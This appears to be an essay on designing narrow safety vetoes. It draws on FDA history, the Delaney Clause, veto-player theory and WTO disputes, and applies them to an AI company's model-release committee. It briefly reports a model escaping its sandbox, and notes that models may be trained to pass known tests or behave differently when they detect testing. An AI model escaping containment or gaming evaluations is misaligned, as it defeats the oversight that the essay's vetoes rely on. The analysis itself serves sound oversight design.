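# Designing Narrow Safety Vetoes That Resist Capture and Paralysis

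## What a safety veto is and the two ways it fails

A safety veto lets its holder stop or delay an action, but only for stated safety reasons, called the grounds of the veto. Drug regulators have one over trials on people, ethics boards have one over research, and some AI companies have given one to a committee that reviews each frontier model (a model among the most capable of its time) before release. A hold is a stop that stays in force until someone fixes the stated defects or the holder lifts it. A partial hold covers only part of an activity, such as one dose of a drug or one group of patients.

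American drug law between 1938 and 1962 came close to a pure safety veto. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had sixty days to disapprove a new drug and could judge only its safety, according to Henninger's *Drug Lag*. If the FDA said nothing in that time, the company could sell the drug. A veto's default is what happens if its holder says nothing before the deadline. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer at the time, recalled that at least one drug reached the market by default, according to Smithsonian Magazine.

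Advice is weaker than a veto. In 1970 an FDA advisory committee on heart drugs recommended against approving propranolol for angina, and later it recommended approval. The agency followed both recommendations, but the papers it gave the U.S. Senate for hearings in 1974 make clear that the decision was the agency's. A general power of approval is wider than a veto. Congress gave the FDA this power in 1962, when it required companies to show that a drug was effective as well as safe, and from then on companies needed the agency's explicit approval.

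An emergency stop interrupts work already under way, usually before the person who orders it has a full explanation. For example, in August 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, paused its frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it (Heath, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, 2026). The next month, the company decided not to release a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of safety concerns (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, 2026). A release veto exists to force decisions like the second one. But a company can hold back its own product without anyone inside it having the power to force that decision.

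A safety veto can fail through capture or paralysis. Under capture, it serves an interest it should check, because its holder either doesn't use it or uses it against a rival. Senator Edward Kennedy suspected this kind of failure in the 1970s, when he investigated alleged industry bias among FDA reviewers, an episode described in Citeline's *Former FDA Commissioner Alexander "Mac" Schmidt (1930-1991)*. Under paralysis, the veto stops or delays so much that it does more harm than it prevents. Critics of the FDA point to beta blockers, which reduce the risk to people who have had a heart attack. Henninger says they went on sale in Europe in 1967 but not in the United States until 1976, with at least ten thousand lives a year at stake. These dates oversimplify, since the FDA approved the beta blocker propranolol for angina in September 1973, but the critics' main complaint is that heart attack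 patients had to wait years.

Mission creep happens when a veto comes to be used on grounds beyond those it was created for. For example, a safety reviewer might hold up a drug because it costs too much. The 1962 law was not mission creep, because Congress widened the FDA's grounds openly and by statute. An override is a decision by another body that lets the action proceed despite the veto, as when two-thirds of each house of Congress overrules an American president.

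### One threshold, two failures

Whoever holds a veto can make two kinds of mistake. *Regulatory Error with Endogenous Agendas* gives the example of a space agency, which may launch a rocket that is bound to fail or ground one that would have flown well. Authors number these errors in opposite orders, so it is safer to call them wrongful release and wrongful block.

Suppose that blocking an action costs D, in lost sales, lost cures or whatever else the delay takes away, and that releasing it brings harm H with probability p. Release then costs pH on average, while blocking costs D for certain. Blocking is the cheaper course when pH is greater than D, which is to say when

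p > D/H.

If delaying a product would cost $20 million and an accident would cost $1 billion, the veto holder should block release when the chance of an accident is above 2% (20 divided by 1,000). At 5%, the expected loss from release is $50 million and the holder should block it, while at 1% the expected loss is $10 million and the holder should let the product go. Forecasters call this the cost-loss model. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) applies it to deciding whether to check an answer before releasing it. Given a 30% chance of a fault, checking is worthwhile if it costs 20% of the loss it would prevent, but not if it costs 40%.

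The rule serves the public only if the holder feels the full loss from delay and the full harm, and few holders do. *Policy Implications of Statistical Estimates* (2020) notes that a measure may burden a policymaker and the public by different amounts, and that the burden can be political or psychological as well as financial. If the holder feels a share a of the loss from delay and a share b of the harm, the holder's own threshold is aD/(bH), which is the right threshold multiplied by a/b.

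A reviewer who will take the blame for any accident but feels only a tenth of the cost of delay weighs $2 million against $1 billion, and blocks once the risk of an accident reaches 0.2%. A manager whose bonus depends on the launch date might feel all of the delay cost but only a tenth of the harm. The manager then weighs $20 million against $100 million, and blocks only if the risk is above 20%. Both may be competent and honest and have read the same test results, but for any risk between 0.2% and 20%, the reviewer blocks and the manager releases.

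Paralysis and the more common kind of capture, in which the veto goes unused, therefore both occur when incentives shift the same threshold, but in opposite directions. (A holder who uses the veto against a rival is different, because that holder gains from the delay and will block at any level of risk, even zero.) At worst, the cautious reviewer spends $20 million to avoid an expected loss of $2 million, which wastes $18 million. The manager's worst case is about ten times as bad, accepting an expected loss of nearly $200 million to save $20 million, for a net loss of nearly $180 million. But products with a risk near 0.2% are probably much more common than products with a risk near 20%, so the reviewer's smaller losses can still add up to a larger total.

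Alexander Schmidt, who ran the FDA from 1973 to 1976, described the pressure toward caution. He said that congressional hearings to criticize approvals had been "so frequent that we aren't able to count them", and that staff had learned from them to be cautious. In a 1974 statement to the Senate, he wrote that in difficult decisions "we will knowingly err in the direction of assuring safety". An article from the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, describes approving a harmful drug as a much worse error, in an official's eyes, than blocking a good one, and attributes the agency's caution to self-interest.

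It is harder to say how much the public lost by this. Henninger cites the economist Sam Peltzman's finding that effective new drugs fell from an average of 43 a year in the decade before the 1962 law to 16 a year in the decade after. Schmidt told the Senate that the decline had begun in the late 1950s, before the law, that it had also happened in England, France and Germany, and that it was mostly in drugs that offered little or no gain over existing ones. FDA staff had rated those gains themselves, which weakens only the last point. *FDA Drug Approval*, a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, put the average approval time at 20 months, 17 of them spent at the agency, and concluded that the process delayed important drugs. There is good evidence for the incentive and for some delay, but Peltzman's before-and-after figures are not enough to establish paralysis.

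No single threshold would suit every case. In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) calculated how much risk of approving an ineffective drug a trial should accept, given how deadly the disease is. (This probability is different from p, but the trade-off is similar.) The usual standard is 2.5%. They calculated 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer, which had no good treatment, and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer. By these estimates, an agency that applies 2.5% to both is too strict on drugs for pancreatic cancer and too lax on drugs for prostate cancer.

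### What a second veto adds

Everything so far concerns a single veto holder, but organisations tend to add more. The political scientist George Tsebelis gave the standard account of what happens then in *Decision Making in Political Systems* (1995). He defines a veto player as a person or body whose agreement is needed for a change. If possible policies are points on a map, each player has a favourite point and accepts any change that is closer to it than the status quo is. The changes a player will accept therefore fill a circle around that point, and a change can pass only if it lies inside every player's circle. Adding a player adds a circle, so the area common to all of them may shrink, vanish or stay the same, but it cannot grow.

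For years the European Union's member governments decided by unanimity, which made each of them a veto player. *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (Tsebelis, 2000) describes how a 1987 treaty introduced qualified majority voting, and the governments then passed hundreds of laws and completed the single market within five years. Other things also changed in Europe in those years, but the result fits the theory's prediction that laws are easier to pass with fewer veto players.

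Adding a veto player whose preferences lie between those of the existing ones changes nothing, because the others already refuse whatever the newcomer would refuse. Tsebelis says that they "absorb" it. A safety committee whose members want exactly what the product team wants is absorbed in this way. A veto over one route may also leave another open. When President Mitterrand of France refused to sign government ordinances, the right-wing majority passed the same measures through parliament as ordinary laws, which he could not veto. The stability that vetoes create is dangerous for a patient with no treatment, but Tsebelis declines to call stability good or bad in general, since that depends on whether one likes the status quo.

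His players know what they want and never misjudge it. The economists Sah and Stiglitz (1985), in *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization*, instead studied people who share a goal but make mistakes. If a project needs the approval of several independent reviewers, its chance of approval is the product of each reviewer's chance of approving it. Suppose each reviewer wrongly blocks 5% of safe projects. A safe project then passes five reviewers with probability 0.95 to the fifth power, or 77.4%, so together they block 22.6% of safe projects.

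Extra reviewers do catch more unsafe projects. Suppose that each reviewer lets through 20% of unsafe projects and that one project in ten is unsafe. As in the earlier example, blocking a safe project costs $20 million and releasing an unsafe one costs $1 billion.

| Reviewers in series | Safe projects blocked | Unsafe projects released | Average value per project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 20% | −$2.9 million |
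| 2 | 9.8% | 4% | $12.2 million |
| 3 | 14.3% | 0.8% | $14.6 million |
| 4 | 18.5% | 0.16% | $14.5 million |
| 5 | 22.6% | 0.03% | $13.9 million |

A second reviewer adds a great deal of value, but a fourth does slightly more harm than good, because hardly any unsafe projects are left to catch and the extra review rejects about another 4% of the safe ones. Sah and Stiglitz show that, in general, a second review is worthwhile if the projects on which two reviewers would disagree are bad on average. Their basic calculations leave out the time that each extra level takes, which would count against long chains, and their analysis ignores incentives entirely.

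These figures also assume that reviewers make independent errors, but in practice reviewers read the same file. An FDA official told the Senate in 1974 that advisory committees quite rarely disagreed with the agency's staff, because good people looking at a correct review tend to reach the same judgement. If five reviewers always agreed, they would block 5% of safe projects and release 20% of unsafe ones, just as a single reviewer would. Real panels fall somewhere between full agreement and independence, so 22.6% is probably too high an estimate of the share of safe projects blocked, and the table overstates the safety gains for the same reason.

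The threshold rule also has a weakness, because it needs a trustworthy estimate of p. *Early warning of road icing from antecedent meteorological conditions* (2026) states that acting at the cost-loss ratio is optimal if the forecast is perfectly calibrated, meaning that events given a 10% chance happen 10% of the time, but the paper does not use the ratio directly as an operating threshold. Road ice forms every winter, so forecasters can check their calibration against past cases, but the first drug or AI model of its kind has no such record. A holder can still ask whether the risk is plausibly above or below 2%, which is easier than naming a figure, but two careful people may answer differently.

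Irreversible harm makes the rule even harder to apply. If H is $1 trillion, the threshold in the example drops to 0.002%, a risk too small for any test to distinguish from zero, so the rule taken literally would block everything. Since a holder can lift a hold once better evidence arrives but nobody can undo a catastrophe, there is good reason to favour a short delay that will produce information. This reasoning gives little support to an indefinite delay, because delay also causes some deaths, which are irreversible too.

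### The case for narrow grounds, and against it

Designers who want a veto's protection without the paralysis usually propose to narrow its grounds. In Tsebelis's terms, a holder who may object only on safety grounds is a veto player for fewer decisions, and the rest remain as easy to change as before. In Sah and Stiglitz's terms, a reviewer with fewer permissible reasons to reject a proposal has fewer occasions to reject one wrongly. Stated grounds also let outsiders check whether a veto was used properly. If a safety committee delays a product because it competes with a favoured one, a rule limiting vetoes to safety makes the delay an abuse, whereas under a general power of approval it might pass for judgement.

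Narrow grounds do much less to control the threshold for blocking. The reviewer who blocks at 0.2% can do so on legitimate safety grounds, and the manager who waits for 20% breaks no rule by staying silent. Deadlines, appointments, pay and overrides have to address both problems. The FDA's years under the safety-only law are encouraging, since Henninger judges that the system worked without significant incident until thalidomide, but the dispute over Peltzman's figures applies here too, because much else changed around 1962.

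Thalidomide is also the best argument against narrowness. The sedative was already on sale in dozens of countries when its American maker applied to the FDA in 1960. Kelsey, who reviewed the application, did not know that the drug caused birth defects. She objected that the physicians' reports were few and relied on testimonials instead of sound studies. According to the FDA's own account, she refused approval because the evidence was inadequate. UChicago Medicine's *How a courageous physician-scientist saved the U.S. from a birth-defects catastrophe* describes how, in February 1961, she came across a letter in a British medical journal about nerve damage in patients' hands and feet. That danger was real, but the drug also caused birth defects, and it went on to deform several thousand babies in Europe. If the law had let her object only to harms on a list, or only to harms she could demonstrate,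 her sixty days would have run out and the drug would have gone on sale in the United States.

Kelsey stopped thalidomide on an open-ended ground, that the company had not shown the drug was safe. Even a veto limited to safety allows that objection. On 10 November 1960, as the deadline arrived, she wrote to the company that its application was incomplete, which gave her another sixty days. A speaker in Scientific American's *Was Thalidomide Safe?* rightly calls this a loophole that let her stall by asking for more information. A reviewer with a threshold of 0.2% could use the same letter to hold up a good drug indefinitely. If missing evidence is to count as a ground for a veto, the veto holder has to say which evidence is missing and what would resolve the objection.

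## Writing down the grounds for a veto

Whoever drafts a veto has to decide whether missing evidence, which was Kelsey's objection to thalidomide, is sufficient grounds for using it. The drafter also has to choose between a list of harms and a general standard, decide whether to set a numerical threshold, and state what the veto holder must ignore.

### The drafting choices

A closed list names the harms that justify a veto, and the holder may not object to anything else. An open standard, such as "unreasonable risk", leaves the holder to decide what counts in each case. The legal scholar Louis Kaplow argued in 1992 that precise rules take more work to write than standards but less work to apply, so they are more worthwhile when similar cases come up often. A company that releases several similar products a year can use one list for all of them. But someone drafting a list for the first product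 of its kind hardly knows which harms to include.

Under American pesticide law, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) can cancel a pesticide's registration for "unreasonable adverse effects", which is an open standard. A cancellation can take four to eight years or more, according to the Congressional Research Service briefing *Pesticide Legislation*. Procedure probably accounts for much of that time, but a vague ground also gives the manufacturer more to dispute. A list of specific grounds leaves less to dispute but can miss a harm that nobody expects, as it probably would have with thalidomide. The FDA's grounds for a clinical hold, which stops a drug trial, include both specific defects and a broad category of unreasonable risk.

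A numerical limit makes the grounds for a veto easier to predict and harder to stretch, and some American AI laws define a catastrophe partly by the number of deaths and the dollar value of the damage. But someone has to estimate the figure that the veto holder compares with the limit. Assessors fill gaps in estimates of cancer risk with assumptions, and the D.C. Circuit observed in *Public Citizen v. Young* (1987) that choosing among those assumptions is partly a matter of policy. Numerical limits also suit some harms better than others. When Congress considered a "negligible risk" limit for pesticides in the 1990s, the Clinton administration objected that nobody knew how to apply it to birth defects or nerve damage.

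Congress settled on a general standard in the statute, a "reasonable certainty" of no harm, and a House committee recorded the numbers it expected the EPA to use. For cancer, the added lifetime risk should be no more than one in a million. For harms that have a safe dose, exposure should be no more than a hundredth of the dose that had no observable effect in animals. Other drafters could copy this arrangement, because a number in guidance is easier to correct than one in a statute or charter.

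The burden of proof decides what happens when the evidence is inconclusive. Suppose a product must fail in fewer than one in 1,000 uses, and the company has run 1,000 tests without a failure. If the true failure rate were exactly one in 1,000, there would still be a 37% chance of seeing no failures, so the company hasn't shown that the product is safe enough, but nobody has shown that it is unsafe. The product stays off the market if the company bears the burden of proof, and goes on sale if the veto holder does. To bring that 37% below 5%, the company would need about 3,000 tests without a failure.

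There is a good case for putting the burden of proof on the company, which has the product and can run the tests. The danger is that the veto holder can always ask for another test. The burden also has no effect on products the veto holder never hears about. For nearly 70 years, American food companies have been able to decide for themselves that a new ingredient is safe and sell it without telling the FDA, according to PBS News' *What additives are in your food?* (2026). The report describes a proposal to make them notify the agency.

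Drafters can also forbid the veto holder to weigh certain factors. Ethics boards, for example, must not count the long-range effects of the knowledge that a study produces. In the pesticide debate, state agriculture departments wanted the EPA to weigh benefits to the farm economy, while the administration wanted it to count only health benefits to consumers. Congress let the EPA cite a pesticide's benefits to keep an existing residue limit above the safe level, but only if the pesticide prevented a greater risk to consumers or a serious disruption of the food supply. Even then, the extra risk could not exceed ten times the safe level in a year or twice the safe level over a lifetime.

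Excluding benefits protects the holder from commercial pressure. But a holder who may not consider D, the loss from delay, can't calculate the threshold D/H, so whoever writes the grounds has to calculate it in advance.

### An absolute ground: the Delaney Clause

In 1958 Congress set such a threshold for cancer at zero. Under the Delaney Clause, named after Representative James Delaney, no food additive counts as safe at any dose if it is "found to induce cancer when ingested by man or animal". As the Ninth Circuit recounted in *Les v. Reilly* (1992), the FDA had allowed small amounts of Aramite, a pesticide known to cause cancer, in food, and Delaney wanted the door to carcinogens in food "slammed shut and locked". Congress added a nearly identical clause for colourings in 1960.

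The rule was defensible given what people knew then. Arthur Flemming, the cabinet secretary responsible for the FDA, told Congress that scientists could judge whether a substance caused cancer but could not reliably set a safe dose of one that did. Some members of Congress also thought that colourings had almost no value. If D is close to zero and nobody can estimate p, the chance of harm, then blocking everything that causes cancer loses little and may save lives. Flemming promised that his department would ask Congress for more discretion once science could support it.

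By 1986 the FDA believed it could estimate these risks. A scientific panel had put the lifetime cancer risk from one cosmetic dye, Orange No. 17, at one in 19 billion at worst, and from another, Red No. 19, at one in nine million. The FDA declared both dyes safe, and the advocacy group Public Citizen sued. The D.C. Circuit accepted the estimates and agreed that the risks were trivial. It compared them with the risk of eating one peanut with the permitted level of a mould toxin every 250 days, which is nine times the risk from Red No. 19. The court still ruled against the FDA, "with some reluctance".

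The judges relied mainly on the contrast between two neighbouring provisions. For every other hazard, Congress had told the FDA to weigh several factors, but for cancer it had written a plain "if A, then B" rule. The FDA also argued that "induce cancer" could mean something more than causing tumours in laboratory animals. The judges rejected this too, because they thought it would create the same exception. They acknowledged that the rule could make people less safe, since a manufacturer barred from using a dye with a one-in-20-million cancer risk might switch to a toxic one with a one-in-10-million risk, but they said only Congress could change the rule.

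In 1992 the Ninth Circuit likewise refused to exempt four pesticides in processed food. The EPA had cited a National Academy of Sciences study suggesting that the clause might bar some pesticides while leaving riskier ones in use, because it covered only residues that became more concentrated in processing. The judges said that neither they nor the agency could revise the scheme.

Congress had already made one exception. In 1977 the FDA proposed a ban on saccharin after high-dose studies in rats, and many scientists, doctors and people with diabetes objected. Saccharin was then the only calorie-free sweetener on the American market. That November Congress passed the *Saccharin Study and Labeling Act* (1977), which barred the government for 18 months from restricting saccharin solely because of existing studies. The law left the FDA free to act on new evidence, ordered more research and required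 a cancer warning on the label. *Public Law 96-273* (1980) extended the moratorium to June 1981, and Congress later renewed it again. The FDA withdrew its proposal in 1991, according to the trade magazine Food Engineering, and Congress repealed the warning in 2000. According to California's environmental health agency, OEHHA, the World Health Organization's cancer agency concluded in 1999 that saccharin causes bladder tumours in rats by a mechanism that does not apply to humans.

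In 1996 Congress exempted pesticide residues from the clause by changing the definition of a food additive. The vote was unanimous, according to the EPA. The clause stayed in force for other additives, including some that almost nobody considered dangerous.

One of these was Red No. 3, a food dye that causes thyroid tumours in male rats. The FDA ended its use in cosmetics on that evidence in 1990 but left it in food for another 35 years, until it acted on a petition that campaigners had filed in 2022. In its order (Federal Register, 2025), the agency concluded that the dye met the ordinary standard of reasonable certainty of no harm. It estimated that people's highest daily intake, relative to body weight, was less than a hundredth of the dose that had no effect on the rats' thyroids. It revoked the approval anyway, "as a matter of law", effective January 2027 for food and January 2028 for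 medicines. The FDA declined to consult an advisory committee because, it said, the decision required no scientific judgement.

The Delaney Clause worked as an absolute ground should, because neither the industry nor two federal agencies could argue their way around it in court. But discretion remained elsewhere, such as in the definition of an additive and the FDA's choice of when to act, and the agency could leave even a mandatory ban unused for decades. The clause also stayed in force after its scientific premise was out of date. Flemming had promised to return to Congress when the science improved, but the law had no review date. An absolute ground makes most sense when little is lost by blocking and nobody can yet measure the risk, and it should have a review date.

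### Boundaries fixed before the results arrive

Clinical trials use a numerical trigger that leaves more room for judgement. Large trials usually have a monitoring board of independent doctors and statisticians who look at the results while the trial is running and can recommend stopping it. Repeated looks make false alarms more likely. If a treatment has no effect and the board applies the usual 5% test at each of five looks, the chance of at least one is about 14%.

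In 1979 the statisticians Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed a boundary that demands overwhelming evidence early on and almost ordinary evidence at the end. The board measures the difference between the two groups in standard errors, a quantity called z. With K looks planned, it considers stopping at look k if z exceeds

C × √(K/k).

For five looks and an overall false alarm rate of 5%, C is 2.04, so the boundary at the first look is 2.04 × √5, or 4.56. The table applies this to a trial with 1,000 patients in two equal groups. About 20% of the patients die, and the board looks at the data after every 200 patients.

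| Look | Patients so far | z needed | Equivalent p-value | Split of deaths that crosses the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 4.56 | 0.000005 | 33 to 7 |
| 2 | 400 | 3.23 | 0.0013 | 53 to 27 |
| 3 | 600 | 2.63 | 0.0084 | 73 to 47 |
| 4 | 800 | 2.28 | 0.023 | 93 to 67 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 2.04 | 0.041 | 113 to 87 |

In this trial the boundary works out to a gap of 26 deaths between the groups at every look. A gap that size is extraordinary among 40 deaths but fairly modest among 200. The board chooses the boundary before seeing any results, so nobody can plausibly accuse the board of moving it to help or hurt the sponsor.

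Boards still treat the boundary as a guide, mainly because it covers only one outcome. The Women's Health Initiative, an American trial of hormone therapy in more than 16,000 women after menopause, used O'Brien-Fleming boundaries and required less evidence to stop for harm than for benefit. In 2000 and 2001, participants were told at the board's request that heart attacks, strokes and blood clots had increased, but the board let the trial continue because the overall balance of harms and benefits was still uncertain. In May 2002, breast cancer crossed its boundary. An index combining the main harms and benefits also pointed to net harm, and the board recommended stopping.

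A board may also know that some deaths are missing from the file, or that another trial has just reported the opposite result. No formula written at the start can allow for all of that. A sensible compromise for a veto is to require the holder, when a result crosses the preset threshold, either to use the veto or to explain in writing why not. The holder could also use it earlier, but would again have to give reasons.

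### Testing whether a safety reason is real

Written reasons are useful only if someone can test them. The World Trade Organization (WTO) has had to find ways to test the reasons for food safety rules, because governments can use these rules to keep out foreign competitors. Its 1995 agreement on health measures lets each country choose its own level of protection, even zero risk. But Article 5.1 requires a country to base its measures on a risk assessment, and Article 5.5 forbids arbitrary differences in protection that amount to discrimination or a disguised restriction on trade.

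Article 5.7 lets a country act provisionally on whatever relevant information exists when the scientific evidence is insufficient for a proper assessment. The country must then seek the missing information and review the measure within a reasonable time. American pesticide law sets a firmer time limit. In an emergency, the EPA can suspend a pesticide before starting the process of cancelling it, but according to the Congressional Research Service, the suspension expires after 90 days unless the agency gives notice that it intends to cancel.

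The best-known test of these rules concerned beef. The European Union (EU) banned growth hormones in cattle and from 1989 refused meat from treated animals. The United States and Canada, whose farmers used the hormones, brought complaints in 1996. The WTO's Appellate Body, which hears appeals in trade disputes, ruled on six hormones in 1998.

The Appellate Body asked whether the risk assessment reasonably supported the ban. It accepted that a responsible government may act on the views of a minority of qualified scientists. But the EU's evidence of cancer risk concerned the hormones in general, while the studies of residues in meat found them safe if farmers used the hormones properly. When the EU replied that farmers might misuse them, the Appellate Body agreed that misuse could count as a risk, but the EU had not assessed how likely or harmful it was. One expert estimated that treated beef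 would give breast cancer to one woman in a million. He had not studied the residues himself, and the Appellate Body found his opinion insufficient. For one of the hormones, the EU had produced almost no evidence.

There was some reason to suspect protectionism, since the EU allowed pig farmers to use two other growth promoters that raised similar worries. The Appellate Body found this difference unjustified, but it declined to call the ban a disguised trade barrier because European consumers were anxious about hormones after scandals over smuggled veterinary drugs. The EU lost even though the Appellate Body accepted that its concern was sincere. This is a useful precedent for judging vetoes, because a reviewer who checks whether the evidence supports the action doesn't have to prove anyone's motives, which is usually very hard.

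The EU had not defended its original ban as provisional, but in 2003 it made the ban on one hormone permanent and defended the bans on the other five as provisional under Article 5.7. In 2008 the Appellate Body overturned a ruling against the new measures, partly because two of the experts consulted had helped to write the international assessments that the EU was disputing. It did not decide whether the bans were lawful. The parties settled in 2009, when the EU agreed to import more hormone-free beef and kept its bans. Article 5.7 required provisional measures to be reviewed within a reasonable time but set no deadline, and the provisional bans were still in force after the dispute ended.

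### Rewriting a vague clause

Suppose an AI company's charter contains this sentence: "The safety committee may block the release of any model that poses an unacceptable risk." The committee could use it to block almost any release, or to justify never blocking one. Four changes would make the sentence more usable.

1. Name the harms. The committee may act only to prevent death, serious injury, a break-in to someone else's computer system, or another harm as serious that it describes in writing. The last entry leaves room for a danger nobody foresaw.
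2. Fix a line in advance. The committee chooses a set of tests before it sees any results, and the line is one harmful act in 1,000 runs. It may still object to a danger that the tests miss, if it explains why.
3. Assign the burden, and limit what the committee can do with missing evidence. The product team must show that the rate is below the line, which takes about 3,000 runs without a harmful act, or about 4,700 with one. If evidence is missing, the committee must name it and may impose a 30-day hold. It may renew that hold only if the team has not supplied what it asked for. This follows Article 5.7, with a date added, and closes the loophole that let Kelsey keep asking.
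4. Exclude the wrong reasons. The committee may not weigh revenue, launch dates, rivals' plans or the company's reputation.

The finished clause might read:

> The safety committee may hold a model's release only to prevent death, serious injury, unauthorised entry into a computer system, or an equally serious harm that it describes in writing. It may do so if the product team has not shown that the model causes such harm in fewer than one in 1,000 runs of tests the committee chose in advance, or if the committee explains in writing why those tests miss a serious danger. If evidence is missing, the committee must name it and may hold the release for 30 days. It may renew that hold only if the team has not supplied the evidence. The committee may not weigh revenue, launch dates, rivals' plans or the company's reputation.

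The new wording gives up some protection. A committee member with a strong but vague sense that something is wrong can no longer stop a release without putting the worry into words. Slow harms, such as users becoming dependent on a model, may never look serious enough to qualify. The number is also less reliable than it appears. Engineers can train a model to pass known tests, a model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested, and 3,000 near-identical runs are much weaker evidence than 3,000 varied ones. Even a true rate just below one in 1,000 would be far too high for a model with millions of users if ordinary use triggered bad behavior as often as the tests do.

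Under the clause, the committee also cannot approve a risky model on the grounds that its benefits are large. A model that can break into computer systems might help hospitals find and repair security weaknesses, and that could justify releasing it to them. The committee would still have grounds to hold it, and someone with the power to override the committee would have to decide whether the benefit was worth the risk.

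## Setting deadlines and partial stops: the FDA clinical hold

Even a veto with well-written grounds can cause paralysis if its holder has no deadline for deciding. The FDA must meet deadlines when it uses a clinical hold, an order that delays or stops a human drug trial. A hold can also cover a single trial or group of patients instead of a whole programme. The FDA issues several hundred holds a year, so this veto has a longer record of use than most.

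### From application to appeal

Before testing a new drug on people, a sponsor, which may be a company, a university or a single doctor, must send the FDA an application that describes the animal tests, the manufacturing and the plan for the trial. Under federal regulations (eCFR), the trial may begin 30 days after the FDA receives the application unless the agency orders a hold. This default guards against paralysis because an overworked or indecisive reviewer can't delay a trial by doing nothing.

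The default under the 1938 drug law had higher stakes because it put a drug on general sale, whereas a first trial usually gives it to a few dozen people under medical supervision. Anyone designing a 30-day window for AI models has to ask whether a release is more like a general sale or a first trial. A reviewer of a proposed trial also can't restart the clock by writing that the application is incomplete, as Kelsey did under the 1938 law. The FDA's comments are only advice unless they come with a hold order.

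The grounds for a hold depend on the trial's phase. Phase 1 trials, the first in people, mainly test a drug's safety and dose. The FDA may hold one if it exposes people to "an unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury", if the doctors running it are unqualified, if the safety brochure they rely on is misleading or incomplete, or if the application contains too little information to assess the risks. Phase 2 and 3 trials test whether the drug works, and the FDA may also hold these if the design is "clearly deficient" for the trial's purpose.

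The narrow Phase 1 grounds and the word "clearly" both guard against paralysis. FDA's *New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biologic Drug Product Regulations*, which issued the rules in 1987, explains both. The agency left Phase 1 design to sponsors to avoid impeding innovation, and accepted that a few badly designed trials might go ahead. Some commenters thought it should not stop any trial over its scientific merits. The FDA replied that people should not run risks in a study that could never produce a useful answer, but it took on the burden of showing that a design flaw was critical.

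Other grounds for a hold have little to do with safety. FDA's *Clinical hold for products intended for life threatening conditions* (2000) added one for trials that exclude men or women only because the drug might harm their fertility or future children. This ground protects patients' access to treatment. The FDA may also hold a trial that isn't designed to be well controlled if it draws patients away from a better trial, or if the commissioner decides that it is against the public interest. Using these grounds isn't mission creep, since they are in the regulations, but a designer who wants a narrow veto should leave out the public-interest ground.

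Before ordering a hold, the FDA must try to resolve the problem with the sponsor, unless patients face an immediate and serious risk. This should prevent holds over problems that a discussion could resolve. In 1987 one commenter wanted 48 hours' notice, and another wanted the FDA to delay holds unrelated to patients' safety or rights until the sponsor had exhausted its appeals. The FDA rejected both proposals because its reviewers had so little time to act.

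The weak point of the duty to consult is timing, because a sponsor gains little from questions that arrive too late to answer properly. The FDA's biologics centre, which handles vaccines and gene therapies, aims to send its questions by day 21 "as resources allow", according to the FDA staff procedure *SOPP 8201* (2026). Marc Scheineson, a lawyer and former FDA official, complained in Pink Sheet's *Gene And Cell Therapy Clinical Holds Decline* (2023) that the questions may start on day 29. That would leave a sponsor one day to answer a question about animal data, for example.

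A division director makes the final decision on a hold. In the biologics centre, the branch chief for the relevant specialty must also agree that the problem could justify one. Sah and Stiglitz studied the opposite arrangement, a chain of reviewers in which any one reviewer could block a project. Requiring several people to agree before blocking leads to fewer wrongful blocks but more wrongful releases.

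The FDA can announce a hold by telephone, with a brief explanation, but it must send written reasons within 30 days. Written reasons guard against paralysis by telling the sponsor what to fix. They also guard against capture, because an official who wanted to help a rival would have to invent a plausible scientific objection and sign it. The FDA first proposed a 15-day limit but doubled it to leave time for a full explanation. Goodwin's *Clinical Holds* (2020), a law firm's guide, advises sponsors to learn as much as possible from the first call, since the details may not arrive for a month.

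Once a hold is in force, the default reverses. The sponsor sends a "complete response" that addresses every defect in the letter, and the FDA must answer within 30 days, a deadline Congress imposed in 1997 and the FDA wrote into its rules the next year. If the agency misses the deadline, the trial stays stopped. This makes sense because by then somebody has identified a problem, and restarting the trial by accident could hurt people.

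But the sponsor has little protection against delay. The 30 days for answering a response start only when the FDA decides the response is complete, and the agency may also find new defects in it. If the agency takes 30 days to explain the hold and another 30 to answer the response, the hold lasts 60 days plus the time the sponsor needs to do the work. If the response is incomplete, the sponsor may wait another month to find out.

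A sponsor that disagrees with a hold can ask for reconsideration, which guards against error or bias in the FDA division that imposed it. An ombudsman handles procedural complaints, such as late replies. For scientific disputes, the sponsor can request a meeting with managers and suggest that the FDA invite outside experts. The FDA adopted this informal system after sponsors had rarely succeeded with a more formal one. The trial stays stopped during the appeal, so a slow appeal does little to help the sponsor.

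In November 2019, the gene therapy developer Regenxbio sued over FDA holds on trials of an eye treatment, arguing that the agency had given no warning or reasoned explanation. The FDA removed the hold two months later, according to Pink Sheet, but it is unclear whether the lawsuit made any difference.

Ending a programme permanently takes more procedure than imposing a hold. The FDA must propose termination, give the sponsor 30 days to respond, and offer a hearing if it rejects the response. It can terminate before a hearing only if there is an immediate and substantial danger, and the head of the drug or biologics centre must then issue the notice. Requiring less for a temporary stop makes sense, but a hold has no expiry date. After a year on hold, the FDA may declare the application inactive, and after five inactive years it may propose termination, but a sponsor that runs out of money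 will have lost its programme long before then.

### Stopping part of a trial

A hold on a trial already under way stops recruitment, and patients in the trial normally come off the drug. NIH's *Responding to a Clinical Hold* (2024), a guide from the government's medical research agency, notes that the FDA may let them continue if the likely benefits outweigh the risks. The order must name the studies it covers. In 1987 a commenter asked whether one unqualified investigator could cause the FDA to halt an entire study with six investigators, and the FDA answered that it would ordinarily stop only that investigator's work.

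A partial hold can cover much less than a whole trial. In December 2021 the FDA placed a partial hold on Bluebird Bio's gene therapy for sickle cell disease that stopped treatment of patients under 18 but not adults. The agency lifted the hold a year later.

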